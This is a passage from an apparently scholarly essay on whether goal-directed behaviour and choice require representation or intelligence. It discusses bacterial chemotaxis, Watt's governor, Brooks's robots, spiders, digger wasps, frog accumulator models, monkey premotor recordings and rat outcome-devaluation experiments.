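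Nothing in this mechanism seems to represent food or a place where food might be. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde go further and say that *E. coli* has no access to its own movement through space. We see the cell climbing a gradient, but the cell has access only to a single quantity that rises and falls.

A bacterium can also pursue food that is not there. In *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), the American biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot use as food. We can explain this without saying that the cell mistakenly represents them as food. Its receptors bind molecules that resemble nutrients, and in its ancestors' surroundings such molecules usually were nutrients.

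### Brooks's robots and Watt's governor

The roboticist Rodney Brooks brought a similar idea to artificial intelligence in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Most robots at the time built a model of their surroundings, used it to plan, and then moved. Brooks built a mobile robot with three layers of control, each connecting sensors to motors. The first moved the robot away from anything its sonar detected nearby. The second sent it in a new random direction every ten seconds or so. The third found a distant place and drove the robot toward it, while the first still steered around obstacles. No part of the robot held a complete model of the room, and Brooks argued that a robot does better to look at the world again than to consult a model of it.

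This is good evidence that a machine can behave sensibly without a central model, but weaker evidence that it can do so without representation. The robot's sonar produced a new map of nearby obstacles every second, and its third layer used measurements of the robot's movement to correct its course after a detour. If a wheel slipped, those measurements would be wrong and the robot would head for the wrong place. Brooks called his robots' behaviour intelligent, but if intelligence requires modelling a situation, a robot with only the first layer is goal-directed without being intelligent.

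In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a simpler machine, James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running at a constant speed as its load changed. The engine turned a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outward and raised the arms, which partly closed the steam valve and slowed the engine. When the engine slowed, the arms fell and opened the valve.

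An engineer today might solve the problem with a computer that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The computer would represent the speed as a number. Van Gelder argued that the governor does not represent the speed. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine influence each other continuously, and the angle matches the speed only when both are steady. He thought that equations for how the two change together described this relationship better than the idea of one thing standing for another, which he considered too crude.

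In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), the American philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. The valve has to respond to the speed but can't do so directly, so it responds to the angle because the angle carries information about the speed. Van Gelder's equations don't rule this out, since a part can stand for something even if its motion can be described mathematically.

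### Is this just representation under another name?

If Bechtel is right about the governor, the same argument seems to apply to the bacterium. *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* says that the process that resets the receptors is often the cell's memory of earlier conditions. The level of methylation guides behaviour because it reflects the concentration of a few seconds ago, and it persists after that concentration has changed. The level could also be wrong, since a fault that added extra methyl groups would make the cell behave as though it had just left richer water. So there is a good case that methylation is a representation.

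Tyler Burge would disagree, because he thinks representation begins with perception. He holds that a creature perceives only if it can keep track of the same feature of the world as its sensations change, as we do when we see a door keep its shape while it swings open. On this view, the bacterium registers chemicals but represents nothing. Burge's stricter standard may be useful for studying vision, but a defender of the necessity claim could fairly ask why we should adopt it here.

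Even if methylation is a representation, it represents how much attractant was around the cell a moment ago, which is not the cell's goal. The activity level to which CheA returns resembles the setting on a thermostat, but it doesn't stand for being somewhere good, because the cell returns to about the same level in rich water and in poor water. The bacterium may therefore pursue a goal it does not represent, even if it represents something else.

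Some theories of representation imply that the cell represents more. In *Biosemantics* (1989), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan discusses bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets direct them down toward water with little oxygen, which suits them because oxygen poisons them. If moved to the southern hemisphere, they swim upward and die. Millikan argues that the pull of the magnet represents the direction of safe water, because the pull has to match that direction for the bacterium to survive. On such a theory, a drop in *E. coli*'s tumbling signal could mean something like "better this way", which comes close to representing the goal.

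Millikan may be right, but her theory does little to support the claim that volition requires intelligence. If any evolved signal that guides behaviour counts as a representation, then representation is as common as life and requires much less than intelligence. *E. coli* has only a running record of recent concentrations and two ways to move. Whichever side is right about whether methylation in the cell represents anything, the cell pursues a goal without intelligence.

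### Are thermostats agents?

Feedback is common, so defining purpose by it gives many things a purpose. If a thermostat has one, so does a toilet cistern, which refills until a float closes the valve. Rosenblueth and colleagues called machines with feedback intrinsically purposeful, but most people would hesitate to say that a cistern wants to be full.

One way to exclude thermostats is to require more of an agent's internal workings. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say that an agent must generate actions toward an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets the first condition and fails the other two. If the heater began cooling the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. But this test seems to exclude *E. coli* too, since the cell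 doesn't represent what its tumbles lead to. The test makes representation part of the definition of agency, so it can't help us decide whether agency requires representation.

Barandiaran and colleagues exclude thermostats from agency without mentioning representation. They set three conditions for being an agent. First, the system must be an individual that produces its own boundary with its surroundings, not just something an observer finds convenient to treat as an individual. Second, it must be the active source of its interaction with those surroundings. Third, it must regulate that interaction by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by that norm. They apply these conditions to five cases.

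| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming in a way that depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

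The condition about being the active source is harder to state than it looks. It can't mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues use three equations instead:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

In the first two equations, the system *S* and its environment *E* affect each other symmetrically under a set of conditions *Q*. In the third, the system changes some of those conditions, *p*, for some period *T*, and no equation describes the environment doing the same. A diver and a person who slips off a cliff fall in the same way, but the diver's own muscles started the fall.

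The norm comes from the need to stay alive. A living cell is a network of chemical processes that need one another to keep going, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad, whatever any observer thinks. A thermostat's owner chooses its setting, and the thermostat keeps working whether the room is warm or freezing. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, and they allow that habits or patterns of brain activity could sustain themselves in a similar way.

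This is a principled reason to treat the bacterium and the thermostat differently, but it fits some cases poorly. A male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while mating, and she often eats him. He seems to be acting, yet the somersault hardly helps to maintain him. Burge ties biological function to survival for mating, which fits the redback better.

*E. coli* is also less clearly an agent on this account than the table suggests. Barandiaran and colleagues specify swimming that depends on metabolism, and they say in a note that the whole system must do the regulating, not a part in charge of it. The chemical pathway described above looks rather like such a part, and Adler's finding shows that it can steer the cell toward substances its metabolism can't use.

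### Spiders and paramecia

The same question arises for animals, since much useful feedback happens inside a creature without the creature doing anything. Harry Frankfurt, whose account of second-order desires described the strongest grade of volition, also considered this problem in much simpler creatures. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he contrasts a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in the same way because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. Only the first spider is acting.

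Frankfurt argued against theories on which a movement is an action because of its causes, such as the agent's beliefs and desires. He thought a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it happens. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under the driver's guidance because the driver would step in if necessary. Frankfurt also distinguished guidance by a creature from guidance by something within it. When our pupils widen in dim light, a mechanism inside us guides the movement, but we don't.

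The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* give the following argument. Spiders' lives contain the same contrast between actions and mere happenings as human lives do. But spiders do not deliberate or have intentions. So intentions can't explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore can't explain it in people either.

The premise that spiders have no intentions is doubtful for at least one group. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* describes experiments on *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. A *Portia* on top of a pillar could see a lure on one of two ramps. To reach the route to either ramp, it had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the lure. Sometimes it had to walk past the wrong route or head directly away from the lure at first. The spiders still took the right route significantly more often than the wrong one, with no previous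 experience of the paths. This is hard to explain unless something in the spider kept track of where the lure was.

This weakens the spider as an example of acting without representing a goal, but Frankfurt could use a less intelligent animal instead. A more lasting problem is that he never fully explains what makes guidance the creature's own. If we say the spider guides its legs when it controls them as an agent, we are using agency to explain agency.

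Burge tries to fill this gap in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), and uses much the same wording in *Origins of Objectivity*. According to Burge's criteria, which Pollon (2019) sets out in *Agency in the Natural World*, primitive action is functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, and it comes from the creature's "central behavioral capacities", not purely from a subsystem. Burge's examples include eating, swimming, navigating and mating. Representation is not among the criteria, and Burge thinks that even single-celled organisms such as paramecia probably act.

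Digestion is useful to an animal, but it fails these criteria because a part of the animal does it. A wolf eats a deer, and its gut digests the meat. Coughing and shivering come closer to meeting them, since we say that the animal coughs or shivers, but Burge calls them passive because they do not normally come from the animal's central capacities. Similarly, he holds that a paramecium acts when it turns the side with its mouth toward food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane.

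Pollon objects that Burge never says what "central behavioral capacities" are in a creature with no brain. In animals with a central nervous system, we can look at what that system controls. The nearest equivalent in a single cell is its nucleus, but the nucleus helps regulate almost everything the cell does, so almost everything would count as action. We could look instead for whatever controls a movement directly. In swimming algae, that is mostly the sensors and electrochemical gates in the cell's outer layers, which don't seem central. Pollon concludes that Burge's account is trivial, because we can interpret it to fit any theory of action.

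That conclusion seems too harsh. Burge says he is offering a guide based on examples, not a definition, and we can tell eating from digestion without knowing exactly where to draw that line in a paramecium. But Pollon does show that Burge's criteria cannot settle whether a disputed cell is acting, and disputed cases are where we would most like help.

Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. He observes that simple organisms rarely respond to just one thing at a time. The water flea *Daphnia* moves up and down through the water each day, using several senses to find the best overall place when its needs conflict. Pollon counts this kind of movement as basic agency, whether or not the animal represents anything.

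### How much volition does this establish?

Bacteria show that goal-directed behaviour does not require intelligence. *E. coli* shows both persistence and plasticity while keeping at most a record of the last few seconds. Anyone who claims that volition requires intelligence must either make an exception for this grade of volition or deny that goal-directed behaviour is volition. The second option is reasonable, and it fits the middle position that Fulda (2017) gives bacteria in *Natural Agency*.

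The evidence is much weaker for voluntary action, which a creature starts itself and could hold back. *E. coli* suppresses its tumbles when the concentration of an attractant rises, but that is the attractant's normal effect, and nothing suggests that the cell could do otherwise if it had a reason to. A spider that waits for the right moment to approach its prey is a better example of restraint, but the spiders that show it most clearly are also the ones most likely to represent their prey.

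When *E. coli* has different attractants on opposite sides, its receptors all feed into the same tumbling signal, and the cell drifts toward whichever attractant has the greater combined effect. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* treats the behaviour of organisms, including chemotaxis, as weighing several goals and choosing a combination of them. But nobody says that a marble chooses when it settles in one dip of an uneven table and not another. Unlike the marble, the bacterium has a stake in the result, but it does not choose either, because it never considers two courses of action and picks one.

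## Does choosing require representing the options?

A bacterium that drifts between two attractants doesn't choose if choosing means considering two courses of action and picking one. But someone could object that a creature can choose without having both courses in mind. An argument from alternatives tries to rule this out:

1. To choose is to take one thing rather than another.
2. The other thing must be an alternative for the creature, and not only for someone watching it.
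3. Something is an alternative for a creature only if the creature represents it.
4. So a creature that chooses must represent at least two options, the one it takes and one it doesn't.

If the argument works, choice between options requires option representation. It would not follow that choice requires intelligence, which takes more than representation.

The first step is nearly a definition, but "rather than" can wrongly suggest that a chooser must prefer one option to the others. A shopper who takes one tin of soup from a shelf of identical tins has no reason to prefer that tin. *Beyond rationalism how reasons explain action* discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that such cases are typical, because the reasons people see for acting usually don't single out the one action they perform. If Raz is right, a chooser does not need to rank the options, and Aristotle's requirement that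 a deliberator measure them by a single standard is too strong.

The second step is easier to accept. Suppose a visitor waits in a room, unaware that there is a door hidden behind the panelling. An observer who knows about the door could say that she had the option of leaving through it, but she did not choose to stay rather than use it.

The third step is the doubtful one. The visitor could have used the door, and using it might have been good for her, but neither fact is enough to make it an alternative for her in the relevant sense. The door must also be able to affect what she does. Representing it would give it that influence, but in a simpler creature something other than representation might do the same.

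### Davidson's demand for language

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that an agent needs far more than an inner state for each option. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he argued that a creature needs language to have thoughts. In "Rational Animals", he left open whether dolphins or apes are rational, but argued that any rational animal must have propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. He thought a creature could have these attitudes only as a set.

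Davidson's argument links intention to language through belief. Someone who intends to climb a tree must have beliefs about the tree and about climbing. Davidson holds that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false. He thinks a creature can get that idea only by communicating with others about a world they share. So on his view, a creature without language has no intentions, and a rat at a fork does not intend to take either branch.

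Davidson supports the link between belief and the concept of belief with an example, recounted on the blog Notes from the Wired. A man thinks there is a coin in his pocket, finds the pocket empty and is surprised. Davidson says that to be surprised, the man must notice a contrast between what he believed and what is true, and so must have a belief about a belief.

Davidson also borrows a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has climbed a different tree. The oak is the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oak or up the oldest tree, and suggests that nothing about the dog could settle the question. *Donald Davidson*, a set of university teaching notes, connects his view with Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it but cannot expect its master to beat it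 tomorrow.

The coin example does not show that every believer needs the concept of belief. When a dog looks under a cushion for its ball, finds nothing and starts searching the rest of the sofa, its expectation has changed. The dog needs one state before it looks and another afterwards, but no thought about either state. Davidson could deny that the dog is surprised in his sense, but he would then need another reason to think that belief requires that kind of surprise.

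The oak example shows that we can draw finer distinctions in language than the dog does, but not that the dog represents nothing. The dog is wrong about where the cat is, just as a map that marks churches without naming them can show a church in the wrong place. Even if Davidson is right about belief, a mental state can represent an option without being a belief in his sense.

### Choosing without words

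In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez agrees with Davidson that a creature needs language to think about its own thoughts, but argues that it can think about the world without language. He also distinguishes two kinds of decision. In the simpler kind, an animal represents its options but does not plan. When it meets a rival, for example, it may see that it could fight or run away, and do one of them without working out what would follow. In the more demanding kind, the animal acts on a belief about what each action would bring about.

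Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, defines a decoupled representation as a state that tracks some part of the world without having the job of controlling any particular behaviour (quoted in Ward 2026, *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*). A cockroach that runs from every puff of air may have a state that tracks puffs, but that state only makes it run. A person's knowledge that a river has flooded could lead them to stay at home, take the bridge or ring a neighbour. Sterelny treats decoupled representations as the nearest equivalent to ordinary beliefs.

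The need for representation may also depend on the problem the animal faces. In "Doing without Representing?" (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described some problems as "representation-hungry". One kind involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Another requires a creature to respond in the same way to things that have little physically in common, as when someone picks out the valuable objects in a room. A frog that snaps at one of two visible flies faces neither kind. A squirrel choosing which of two buried stores to visit faces the first, since it can't see either store. The third step of the argument from alternatives is therefore much stronger for absent options than for visible ones.

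Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can act for reasons without having general concepts. On her account, an agent must be able to combine the same end with different means and the same means with different ends, and to make mistakes by its own standards. An animal might meet these conditions in one setting and fail them in another, so she speaks of "islands of practical rationality".

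The psychologist Sarah Boysen and her colleagues let a chimpanzee called Sheba point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the remaining dish to Sheba. She kept pointing at the larger pile and so kept getting the smaller one. When the researchers replaced the sweets with numerals, which she had already learned to read, she pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. Sheba could act on the rule, but only when she was not looking at the food. The experiment suggests that how an animal represents its options can affect whether it chooses well, even when the options stay the same.

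Hurley contrasts such agents with animals that respond without taking account of means and ends. An animal that has learned to approach the place where food arrives will keep approaching even if this makes the experimenter withhold the food. It is not approaching in order to get the food, although it might approach less once the food has made it sick.

In *Charting control-space*, a reply to Hurley, Sterelny agrees that many animals are neither full intentional agents nor bundles of habits. But he doubts that everyday terms such as "intention" are the right ones for the systems in between. His doubt also applies to "option". We may be able to describe exactly how an animal's behaviour depends on two sources of food without finding anything in the animal that neatly matches our idea of an option.

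### The wasp that repeats itself

Writers often cite *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasps, as an example of an animal with no options in mind. A female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. In the usual story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. This happens forty times, and she never pulls the cricket straight in. She seems not to have that option in mind, though an observer can see it. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such mindless routine.

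Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that it had always been misleading. Fabre reported that one wasp repeated the routine forty times, but also that wasps of the same species in another colony soon began to drag the cricket straight in. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on a related species, and on the first day their wasp took the prey straight in after four repetitions. A popular science book of 1931 described Fabre's wasp and the Peckhams' wasp in the same paragraph. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who probably took the story from that book, retold only the part about Fabre's wasp.

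The most careful test Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine and took the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in badly. Another researcher watched a wasp on a sandy slope lose her caterpillar six times when she let go of it to turn around. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle and braked it with her legs as she turned.

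So the wasp is a poor example of total rigidity. But breaking the routine does not show that a wasp considered two options. Each visit might weaken her urge to inspect the burrow until it is weaker than her urge to drag the cricket inside. The wasp on the slope is more impressive because she did something new, but she could have found the new grip by trial and error.

### Signals that describe and direct

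Most of the moderate views explain an animal's choices by combining its picture of the world with its goals, which they treat as separate. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that this separation evolved late. She calls a simpler kind of representation "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, because it both describes the world and directs behaviour.

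When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call has the descriptive content that there is food here, and the directive content that the chicks should come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to running, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, recalling that they want to eat, and inferring that they should run. A creature needs to make that kind of inference only if it stores facts it has no immediate use for, or has goals it doesn't yet know how to reach.

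Millikan extends this idea to perception. An animal that sees a gap in a hedge may see it as something to go through, and she counts this as a representation of a possible action. An animal that sees two gaps could therefore represent two options without beliefs or desires. She rejects Davidson's conditions for having an intention, but her account supports the claim that choosers represent their options.

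It may support that claim too easily, because it lets a great many inner states count as representations. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding Millikan's claim about simple representations to the core of theories like hers implies that every representation both describes and directs. More sophisticated animals would then have no purely descriptive beliefs.

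Ward proposes a stricter rule, under which a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it could bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, can count as representing a grasp because it can produce the grasp with different fingers or from different starting positions. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes one muscle contract is only a trigger. The rule is useful, but it depends on how finely we divide behaviour. If a chick's turning left and turning right to reach the hen count as two behaviours, even a very simple state in its brain could pass.

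### The power to hold back

The philosopher Helen Steward rejects the idea that an agent must deliberate about its alternatives. In *Do Animals Have Free Will?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), she distinguishes one-way powers from two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because in the right conditions it cannot do anything else. A seated person has a two-way power to raise an arm, because they can raise it or not. She thinks many other animals have two-way powers too. A dog can urinate now or run after a stick, and a spider may be able to settle where to build its web.

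Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, says that animals "settle" what they will do all the time, usually without deciding consciously. They may still represent something. According to *A Metaphysics for Freedom #3* (2020), a blog post that quotes from her book, our ordinary concept of an agent includes rudimentary states such as trying, wanting and perceiving. But none of these states has to be about a course of action the animal doesn't take.

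Steward clarifies this in her reply to a dilemma from the philosopher Kim Frost. Frost assumes that a power is defined by what it is a power to do. If a single description covers both standing up and refraining, the supposed two-way power is a one-way power. If no single description covers both, it is two one-way powers. Steward answers that the "two ways" are using the power to stand up and leaving it unused, both of which are possible for the animal in the same conditions. Not standing up is therefore not a second action that the animal has to perform, and we have no obvious reason to think that the animal must represent it.

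This is a good objection to the argument from alternatives if the alternative is just not acting. A cat that stops halfway across a lawn doesn't need an image of itself stopping. But the ability to hold back marks an action as voluntary, and a voluntary action need not involve a choice between options. When the dog chases the stick instead of urinating, the alternative is another action. Steward's reply to Frost does not explain how that alternative affects the dog's behaviour.

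Steward also requires that the animal could have acted differently even if everything up to that moment had been the same. It is hard to see how this differs from luck. She once thought that a radium atom, which may emit a particle at a random moment, had a two-way power too. She now denies this because nothing about the atom explains why the particle leaves when it does. But if two spiders are identical in every respect until one goes left and the other goes right, nothing about either spider beforehand explains the difference. We can avoid the problem by dropping this requirement and asking only whether an animal holds back when it has a reason to.

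### Two accumulators

A simple mechanism can settle on one of two actions without deliberating. Suppose a frog has a fly on each side, and its brain contains two groups of cells, one that makes it snap left and one that makes it snap right. Each group accumulates activity while its fly is in view, and each inhibits the other. The frog snaps as soon as either group's activity reaches 10. This example simplifies a model that the psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland published in 2001.

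If *L* and *R* are the activity of the left and right groups, then at each step:

next *L* = *L* + *a* − *wR*

next *R* = *R* + *b* − *wL*

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs from the two flies, and *w* is the strength of the inhibition. Activity cannot fall below zero. Suppose the left fly is closer, so that *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, and that *w* = 0.3.

| Step | Left | Right | Left's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
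| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 7.47 | 3.48 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 3.24 | 6.19 |
| 5 | 11.45 | 2.41 | 9.04 |

The left group passes 10 at the fifth step and the frog snaps left. The right group's activity rises at first and then falls, although its fly has not moved. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows why. If *D* is the left group's lead, next *D* = (1 + *w*)*D* + (*a* − *b*), so the lead grows by 30 per cent at each step and then by 1 more. Without inhibition, the right group would reach 10 one step after the left, and the frog might start to snap at both flies.

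If both inputs are 3, neither group wins, because each group's activity after *n* steps is 10(1 − 0.7ⁿ), which approaches 10 but never reaches it. The frog would starve like Buridan's ass, the donkey that cannot choose between two equal piles of hay. But if the left group starts 0.1 ahead, it passes 10 at the ninth step. Real nerve cells are noisy, so they would soon break the tie.

We could describe the two groups as representing the options or as merely competing, and the equations fit both descriptions. Nobody thinks that streams represent anything, yet two streams that drain the same lake can compete in much the same way, because the one that cuts its channel faster lowers the water and leaves less for the other.

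The case for representation is stronger for the frog than for the lake. The left group's activity reflects the presence of a fly, guides the snap for that reason, and could be wrong, as when a fluttering leaf sets it off. By Ward's rule, however, the left group is just a trigger if it can only produce the same flick of the tongue, but it may represent catching the fly if it can also make the frog hop, turn or lean to catch it.

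Another test is to remove both flies after the third step, so that both inputs drop to zero. The left group's activity falls from 7.47 to 6.43 and then to 6.05, where it stays. The right group's falls from 3.48 to 1.24 and then to zero. The frog keeps a trace of the left fly after it has gone, which is some evidence of representation. But it keeps no trace of the right fly, because the inhibition that helps it settle on one option also erases the record of the other. This mechanism would therefore not be enough for a creature that had to choose between two absent options.

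### Monkeys with two targets

In 2005, the neuroscientists Paul Cisek and John Kalaska reported what looked like direct evidence of two represented options. They recorded neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex of monkeys that could see two targets in opposite directions. After a delay, a coloured cue indicated which target to reach for. *Should I stay or should I go?* reports that the neurons specified both reaches at once, soon after the targets appeared. When the cue came, activity for the correct reach grew stronger and activity for the other faded, much as in the frog.

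Many researchers accepted this interpretation. In *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues (2016) wrote that the region appears to represent all possible actions simultaneously. Some of the same researchers later challenged this view. In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) pointed out that the earlier studies had recorded few neurons at a time and averaged over many trials. If a monkey plans to reach left on some trials and right on others, the average can look like two simultaneous plans even though the monkey has only one at a time.

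Cisek and Kalaska had used a control analysis to rule out the possibility that averaging trials with one plan each had made it look as if the monkey held two at once. Dekleva and colleagues showed that this analysis works if the monkey guesses each target equally often, but fails if it almost always starts with a favourite. They then recorded many neurons at once in two monkeys to examine single trials. When they averaged the trials, they too found apparent signs of two plans. They also scored how closely the activity at each moment matched both plans together. In simulations of a monkey with two plans, 84 per cent of the scores for one animal and 87 per cent for the other were above a cut-off. In the real recordings, only 6 and 3 per cent were. The activity nearly always matched a single reach, and the monkey's first plan often predicted which target it would pick when it had a free choice.

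This is strong evidence against two simultaneous plans in that task, but the 2005 task required the monkeys to remember more. In the 2018 task, both targets vanished and then the correct one reappeared, so the monkeys did not need to remember either. In the 2005 task, the targets also vanished, but the later cue gave only a colour, so the monkeys had to remember where the colours had been. Since the targets were always opposite each other, a monkey could have remembered only that red was on the left and worked out that blue was on the right. Either way, it kept enough information to reach for whichever target turned out to be correct, even if it never planned two reaches at once.

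Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019), in *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity...*, found signs of a decision in the dorsal premotor cortex only when the monkeys knew which response went with which stimulus. This suggests that the region represents options as particular movements. A monkey could still represent the targets, or the juice it hopes to get, elsewhere in its brain.

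### The least that option representation could be

At a minimum, a creature represents its options if, before it acts, it has or can recover inner states that stand for at least two things it could do or bring about. Each state must be able to be wrong, or to direct the creature toward something it then fails to achieve. The option the creature does not take must also be able to affect its behaviour, so that it would have taken that option if that option had seemed better or the chosen one had become impossible.

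Suppose a squirrel is about to cross a gap by a branch, and the branch breaks. If the squirrel runs straight to a second branch that is out of sight, it probably already had that route available as an option. It didn't need language or thoughts about its own thoughts, and it didn't need to picture both routes at once, measure them by a common standard, or predict what would happen at the end of each.

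With this modest definition, the third step of the argument from alternatives is plausible whenever the options are out of sight, because nothing outside the creature can then make the neglected option influence its behavior. The step is less convincing for the frog with two flies in view, because both flies can influence its behavior directly. Someone could say that the frog chooses without representing its options, or that it does not really choose, but the difference would be largely about how to use the word "choose".

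Even when choosing requires representing the options, it may require very little intelligence. A frog that could remember where two flies had been, and turn to the second place when it found the first empty, would represent two options, but it might still be unable to find its way around a pane of glass.

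## Which animals act on represented outcomes and options?

When a branch breaks and a squirrel runs to another one that it cannot see, it probably represented that route as an option. But an observer in the wild can't be sure, because the squirrel might have taken the same route out of habit. Psychologists try to distinguish these explanations in the laboratory by changing something that should matter to an animal only if it knows what its action brings about, and then seeing whether the animal acts differently.

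The method rests on two criteria that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). An act must depend on a belief about what it causes (the belief criterion) and on a desire for that outcome (the desire criterion). A rat meets both if it presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food pellets and it wants the pellets. Neither criterion includes a test for language, so Heyes and Dickinson ask much less of an animal than Davidson did.

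Heyes and Dickinson insist on experiments because natural behaviour is a poor guide to whether an animal acts on beliefs. Sunflowers turn toward the sun, which is good for them, but few people think the plants believe anything about it. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson reply to two critics that evolution fits automatic responses to an animal's normal surroundings, so those responses will look rational there. An experimenter can distinguish them from actions based on beliefs only by creating a situation where the usual response no longer makes sense.

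### Spoiling the reward

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter spoils the pellets, either by letting the rat eat until it wants no more or by following a meal of them with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing.
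4. The experimenter compares its pressing with that of rats whose pellets have kept their value.

The rat never gets a spoiled pellet by pressing the lever, so it cannot learn directly that pressing has become a bad idea. If it presses less anyway, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, call behaviour that passes this test "goal-directed". A bacterium's swimming is goal-directed in a much less demanding sense, so "outcome-sensitive" is a clearer name for behaviour that passes the test.

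Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the first clear result in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The researchers then paired illness with the earned pellets for some rats and with the free pellets for others. In the test, the rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed the lever less than the others. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food they used to eat in the test chamber, so a general dislike of the chamber cannot explain the difference.

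In 1982 Adams had one group of rats make 100 rewarded lever presses and another make 500, then spoiled the pellets for half of each group. After 100 presses, rats with spoiled pellets pressed less than rats with good ones, but after 500 they pressed about as much. *Investigating habits* explains that if pressing has become an inflexible response to the sight of the lever, with no representation of the outcome, spoiling the pellets should not affect it.

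Practice doesn't always produce habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many experiments found none even after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. Perhaps having to choose keeps the outcomes relevant, whereas a rat with one lever and one food has little reason to track what the lever earns.

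### The lever and the chain

Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets, which are worth 10 to it, or pull a chain for sugar, which is worth 8. It could learn to prefer the lever in two ways.

In model-free choice, the rat stores one number for each action and adjusts it after every reward:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

If the lever's value starts at 0, it rises to 1 after one pellet, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three. After 50 pellets it is about 9.95. With enough practice, the lever's value settles at 10 and the chain's at 8. These values show how rewarding each action has been, but not what the reward was.

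In model-based choice, the rat stores what each action leads to and works out the value when it needs it:

value of an action = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × what the outcome is worth now)

If the lever always produces a pellet and the chain always produces sugar, this also gives 10 and 8. The two kinds of rat behave identically until someone spoils the pellets, reducing the pellets' value to 0.

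| How the rat chooses | Pellets | Lever | Chain | First choice in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Good | 10 | 8 | Lever |
| Stored values | Spoiled | 10 | 8 | Lever |
| Predicted outcomes | Good | 10 | 8 | Lever |
| Predicted outcomes | Spoiled | 0 | 8 | Chain |

The stored value of the lever is out of date, but only pressing the lever can change it. If the test delivered spoiled pellets, each press would bring a reward of 0, and the lever's value would fall to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. The model-free rat would switch to the chain on its fourth response. An experimenter who counted responses over a whole session might think the rat had predicted the outcome.

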